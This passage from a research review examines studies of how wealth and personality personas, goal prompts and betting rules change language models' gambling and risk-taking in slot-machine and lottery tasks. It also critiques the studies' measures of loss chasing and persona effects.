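| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 1 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 5 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 50 | 63.4 |

In each round, the model chose a bet or stopped, and it rated the risk, the machine's fairness and its own confidence. It played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds with each persona on each of three machines, making 6,950 decisions in total.

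A win paid twice the bet on every machine. If the chance of winning is p, the average change per dollar bet is 2p − 1. One machine paid out 50 per cent of the time, so players broke even on average. Another paid out 35 per cent of the time and cost players an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. On the third, a streak machine, the chance of winning started at 40 per cent and rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80 per cent. The model was not told any of these odds.

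Patience alone may not be enough to profit from the streak machine, which Dubedy describes as profitable for patient players. If the chance of winning returns to 40 per cent after a win, as a rule about consecutive losses implies, someone who always bets the same amount wins about 45 per cent of rounds and loses about 10 cents per dollar bet. To make a profit, the player has to bet little at first and more after three or more losses in a row, when the chance of winning is above one half.

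### Who chose to stop

The rich persona's average of 1.1 rounds includes the decision to stop as a round. Its 150 sessions contain 166 decisions, but only about 16 were bets, so it usually left without playing. When it played, it bet about $100, or 1 per cent of its balance.

The poor persona almost never chose to stop. It seems to have bet in 5,604 of its 5,609 decisions and stopped only about five times in 150 sessions. The other sessions presumably ended when the money ran out or after 50 rounds. Its bets averaged $6.74, so it lost about $2 a round on the 35 per cent machine, and $50 would last about 25 rounds. The average session length of 37.4 rounds therefore depends on how long the money lasted as well as on the persona's willingness to play.

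Dubedy interprets the results using *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge gains and losses against a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern without being instructed to.

The goals in the prompts make that hard to accept. Telling a model to avoid unnecessary risk comes close to telling it not to gamble, and telling it to take calculated risks encourages it to play. Dubedy replies that the prompts don't specify details such as how long to play. But the balance and the goal always changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Researchers could separate them by giving the $50 player the instruction to preserve wealth and the $10,000 player the instruction to take risks.

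Wealth alone gives little reason for this difference in play. All three personas faced the same odds, and the rich one could most easily afford to learn them by betting, since twenty $1 bets would have cost it at most 0.2 per cent of its money.

### How much the model learned from results

The poor persona's stated risk stayed near 65 throughout a session, and its rank correlation with the round number was 0.03, where 0 means no trend. The middle-income persona's stated risk rose somewhat in the first few rounds, with an overall correlation of 0.32. The rich persona's sessions were too short to show a trend.

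The correlation between reported risk and round number is a weak test of learning, because a player on a 50 per cent machine has no reason to report steadily rising or falling risk. The fairness ratings are better evidence. They averaged 60.0 for the 50 per cent machine, 54.3 for the 35 per cent machine and 55.5 for the streak machine. GPT-4.1 therefore responded to some difference between the machines, but it labelled the 35 per cent machine "uncertain" in 93 per cent of decisions and probably biased in only 2 per cent.

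Some uncertainty was reasonable. Suppose a player knows that a machine pays out on either 35 or 50 per cent of rounds and considers both equally likely. After ten typical rounds on the 35 per cent machine, the evidence favours the correct answer by only about 1.6 to 1. After 50 rounds, the ratio is about 10 to 1. A good learner would be unsure at first but should be much more confident by the end of a long session.

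The middle-income persona seems to have stopped when it rated the risk as higher, so its ratings may have influenced its decisions more than the pooled results suggest. The published averages imply that its stated risk averaged at least 58 when it stopped, compared with 40 over all its decisions. Across all personas, stated risk averaged only 40 when the model stopped and 59 when it bet, but nearly all the stops came from the rich and middle-income personas, which generally gave lower ratings, and most of the bets came from the poor one.

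None of the personas showed clear *loss chasing*, which means betting more to win back lost money. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses. The poor persona's bets were about the same after wins and losses. Dubedy also planned an "explorer" persona that would test the machine systematically, but a content filter blocked the prompt. That persona might have shown whether GPT-4.1 could learn the odds.

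### Fixed and variable bets

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested six models on a slot machine with a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the bet. The average loss is 10 cents per dollar bet (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1), so a player who wants the most money on average should leave without betting.

Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Every bet was $10 under fixed betting, while under variable betting the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt by including or leaving out each of five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout and the chance of winning. The table shows averages over all 32 combinations.

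| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Rounds, fixed | Rounds, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Part of this difference arises because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and most fixed-bet games ended sooner. With variable bets, a player can lose everything in one round. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies followed a single large first bet. Llama lost money more slowly. It bet an average total of $570 per game and lost about $60, close to the expected loss of 10 per cent of the amount bet.

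Lee and colleagues therefore compared the two rules with the same maximum bet. The model had to bet the maximum each time it played under the fixed rule, but could bet less under the variable rule. These are the average bankruptcy rates for the two GPT models and Gemini.

| Maximum bet | Must bet the maximum | May bet less |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3% | 10% |
| $30 | 5% | 42% |
| $50 | 33% | 55% |
| $70 | 7% | 53% |

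Models that could make smaller bets went bankrupt more often, because they kept playing. Part of the gap arose because some models refused to start when they had to bet a large amount. When $70 bets were compulsory, the GPT models played in only 36 and 64 per cent of games. But Gemini played every game whether it had to bet $70 or could bet any amount up to $70, and its bankruptcy rate was still higher when it could bet less, at 62 per cent compared with 20 per cent.

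The prompts in this comparison included all five additions. Without them, neither GPT model went bankrupt under either rule, so the freedom to choose a bet did not cause bankruptcy by itself, at least in those models.

### Choosing again after a loss

A further experiment with Llama changed one part of the betting rule at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after the first loss | Average rounds |
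|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Llama names one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Llama chooses a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Llama chooses a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

The large increase in bankruptcy came when Llama could choose a new bet after seeing the last result. It then always kept playing after its first loss, and its average bet was lower than when it chose one amount and kept it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freedom to change the bet raises bankruptcy because loss chasing happens when the model makes that decision.

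The change in the question might also have contributed, because asking a model to choose an amount each round may encourage it to name one instead of stopping. Researchers could first ask "Do you want to play again?" and request a bet only if the model says yes.

If models behave differently when they can choose again, a persona could also change how a model plays the balloon task when it decides pump by pump, without changing the number of pumps it states beforehand.

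### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing using r, the bet divided by the balance. For each round that follows a loss, they calculate

max(0, (new r − old r) / old r)

and then take the average. After a single loss, this share rose by 58 per cent on average under variable betting and by 10 per cent under fixed betting. After a single win, it rose by 28 per cent under variable betting and couldn't rise under fixed betting.

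The share of the balance that a player bets can rise even if the bet stays the same. Someone who bets $20 out of $100 and loses has $80 left, so another $20 bet raises the share from 20 to 25 per cent, a relative increase of 25 per cent. For the share to rise by 58 per cent, the player would have to bet about $25.

Counting every fall as zero also makes random betting look like escalation. A player who flips a coin each round to bet either 10 or 20 per cent of the balance has a one in four chance of doubling that share in the next round, so the score averages 25 per cent after both wins and losses. The 28 per cent after a win could be mostly this kind of random variation. The 58 per cent after a loss is stronger evidence of a reaction to losing, but some of it comes from the smaller balance.

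The models' written reasons add some support, since words about recovering losses appeared more often under variable betting in five of the six models. But the researchers counted keywords, which treats a warning against chasing losses the same as a decision to chase them. One of their examples is a GPT-4.1-mini response warning that raising bets to recover losses could use up the remaining money.

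### Setting a goal

Lee and colleagues tested goals more carefully in an investment game. In each round, the model could stop or choose one of three gambles. In the runs with Llama and Gemma, these paid 9 times the stake with a 10 per cent chance, 3.6 times with a 25 per cent chance or 1.8 times with a 50 per cent chance, so each lost 10 per cent of the stake on average.

Telling the models to set their own target raised the average bankruptcy rate across all six from about 19 to 36 per cent. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference in this game. The effect of setting a target ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 0.3 for Gemma, whose increase could easily be chance.

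Models often raised their target during the game. If only explicitly stated goals are counted, this happened in 25 to 37 per cent of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a model that states no target has none to raise. The rate with the goal prompt is still informative, because a model could instead have kept its target and stopped on reaching it.

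A target can make large bets sensible even when the odds are bad. If a slot machine player starts with $100 and plays until they have at least $200 or go broke, betting $5 at a time gives them about an 11 per cent chance of success, because the machine's advantage adds up over many rounds. Betting $50 gives them about 43 per cent, although leaving immediately would still leave them with more money on average. A goal prompt can therefore increase a model's risk taking without making it reason badly, and the mistake may lie in choosing such a target in the first place.

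The researchers also steered Llama and Gemma using the difference between their activations during bold and cautious betting. Adding this direction raised the bets in both models. On Gemma, the goal prompt made bets rise more steeply as the researchers strengthened the steering. They also built directions from three gambling games and tested ten combinations of direction and game on Gemma. Seven changed play as predicted, but the researchers had set a pass mark of eight. Only four of the ten tested a direction on a game other than the one it was built from, and three of those worked. The balloon and card directions in the earlier steering study barely transferred, but four tests on one model are too few to show that gambling directions transfer better.

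### What the word "addiction" can mean here

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe behaviour and don't claim that the models feel cravings or suffer withdrawal. They measure whether models make large bets, bet a larger share of their balance after losses and raise their targets. These behaviours resemble some signs that clinicians look for in people who gamble too much, so the comparison can help researchers decide what to monitor.

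The measures don't justify a diagnosis. Each game started with $100 and no memory of earlier games, so the study can't show a habit that builds up or continues despite harm outside the game. No people played the game, so there is no evidence that the models bet more like problem gamblers than like ordinary players who misunderstand the odds.

Poor understanding seems to explain part of the result. When Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best, bankruptcy under variable betting with a maximum bet of $70 fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini and from 82 to 47 per cent for Llama. Stating only the payout and the chance of winning helped much less, lowering bankruptcy by 5 to 8 percentage points among prompts with the same number of additions. Gemini apparently needed the prompt to state that stopping was best, and Llama often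 kept betting even when it did.

### Why money and goals might work when traits don't

Descriptions of self-control and thrill-seeking had little or no detectable effect on play in the card and balloon studies. One possible reason is that these traits don't bear directly on the decision, as wealth and goals do. A $10 bet is a fifth of a $50 balance but a thousandth of a $10,000 balance. Poverty can also suggest a goal, such as winning enough to pay a bill. The word "disciplined" doesn't change the stakes or the goal, so the model has to infer what a disciplined person would do.

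This is a hypothesis, but other results fit it. Stated intentions to take risks changed pumping in the balloon study, and personas with such intentions played very differently in the foraging game. Lee and colleagues' investment results suggest that a specific target can matter more than a general instruction to earn as much as possible.

The slot-machine models could also write down their reasons and respond to results, while the card and balloon models in the trait studies mostly gave a single number. These differences could explain the larger effects in the slot-machine studies even if wealth and goals have no special influence. A fair test would use the same model and machine throughout, combine high and low balances with a cautious goal, a bold goal or no goal, and add a thrill-seeking persona with no information about money. If the balance mattered only when the prompt included a goal,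 Dubedy's result would be weak evidence about the effect of wealth itself.

### Big Five prompts and one-off gambles

The hypothesis can't be a strict rule, because trait descriptions have sometimes changed risky choices. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) prompted models with adjectives associated with one Big Five trait at a time, using words such as "very" or "extremely" to set the strength. They asked for the smallest sum the model would accept instead of a gamble. For a 90 per cent chance of $100, a player who cares only about average winnings would name $90.

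The researchers fitted a formula from prospect theory to the answers for 56 gambles. As in the formula for the Iowa task, a gain of x has the value x^α. If the player judges probabilities accurately, a 50 per cent chance of $100 is worth $50 when α is 1, about $42 when it is 0.8 and about $56 when it is 1.2. A higher α means more willingness to take risks for gains. A similar parameter, β, applies to losses, and a higher β means more caution.

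People higher in openness tend to take more risks for gains and fewer for losses. If the models matched this pattern, both correlations in the table would be positive. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Model | Openness level and α (gains) | Openness level and β (losses) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* |
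| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed the human pattern, both Gemini models showed the opposite pattern for gains, and the rest showed no clear effect on gains. A trait prompt can therefore change risky choices, but the direction of the change depends on the model. These correlations measure how consistently the answers changed, not how much. Even the strongest openness prompts did not make GPT-4o outright risk-seeking for gains.

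Some results in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) changed between the preprint and the published version. The correlation between extraversion and GPT-4o's α fell from 0.28, which was significant, to 0.21, which was not. GPT-4 Turbo's significant reversal of the human pattern also disappeared. The two versions used different kinds of correlation, which may explain some of the change, but the weaker effects are fragile.

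The adjectives could also have affected the model's arithmetic instead of its risk appetite. Hartley and colleagues give "intelligent–unintelligent" as an example of the adjective pairs they used. If a low-openness prompt described the model as unintelligent, it might have deliberately miscalculated the value of a gamble, and the error would then appear in the formula's result as a risk preference. Asking the model to calculate the average winnings as well as name its price would help distinguish miscalculation from risk preference.

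These gambles also leave out much of what happens in a slot-machine or balloon game. The model sees the odds, names one price and never finds out whether the gamble would have won. A persona that changes that price may not affect when the model stops playing after a run of losses.

### Testing an unrelated persona

A change in play after a persona prompt doesn't prove that the intended trait caused it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of a person's attitude to risk also changed choices that should have been unrelated. For example, switching a simulated user from cautious to risk-seeking could change whether the model picked a vivid or a muted phone case.

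Telling the model that the user had no colour preference did not solve the problem. The researchers tested five open models on 477 simulated situations, some of which paired attitudes to time with choices of sound. When the user was said to have no preference, the supposedly unrelated choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76 per cent of situations, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced that share to at most 3.6 per cent.

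Conversely, when the prompt said that the user liked muted colours, models chose the riskier option less often in a task about sales regions. In a separate test with new questions, preferences on the muted or low side reduced the intended effect of the main description by 12 per cent on average, and by 24 per cent in the most affected model. In another task, colour labels on investment brochures changed the estimated effect of a risk persona by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models correctly reported having no colour preference.

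Studies of risk personas therefore need unrelated personas for comparison, such as a punctual person. Suppose a model plays 20 rounds with no persona, 12 as a cautious person and 13 as a punctual one. Comparing only the first two would suggest that caution shortened the game by eight rounds. But the game was also seven rounds shorter with the punctual persona, so most of the reduction might come from describing any orderly person, or from using any persona at all.

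Researchers could test 20 or 30 unrelated personas, describing things such as hobbies, music and furniture, because a single one may not be neutral. Punctuality, for example, may suggest carefulness. They could then measure how much play varies among these personas. A cautious or thrill-seeking persona would have to change play by more than that, just as a steering vector has to have a larger effect than vectors in random directions.

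None of the studies of wealth or trait personas in this section included such a comparison. Dubedy had no persona without a wealth description, and Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test randomly assigned trait prompts. The difference between almost never playing and almost never stopping is probably too large for an unrelated description to explain. An unrelated description could much more easily explain the smaller correlations with openness.
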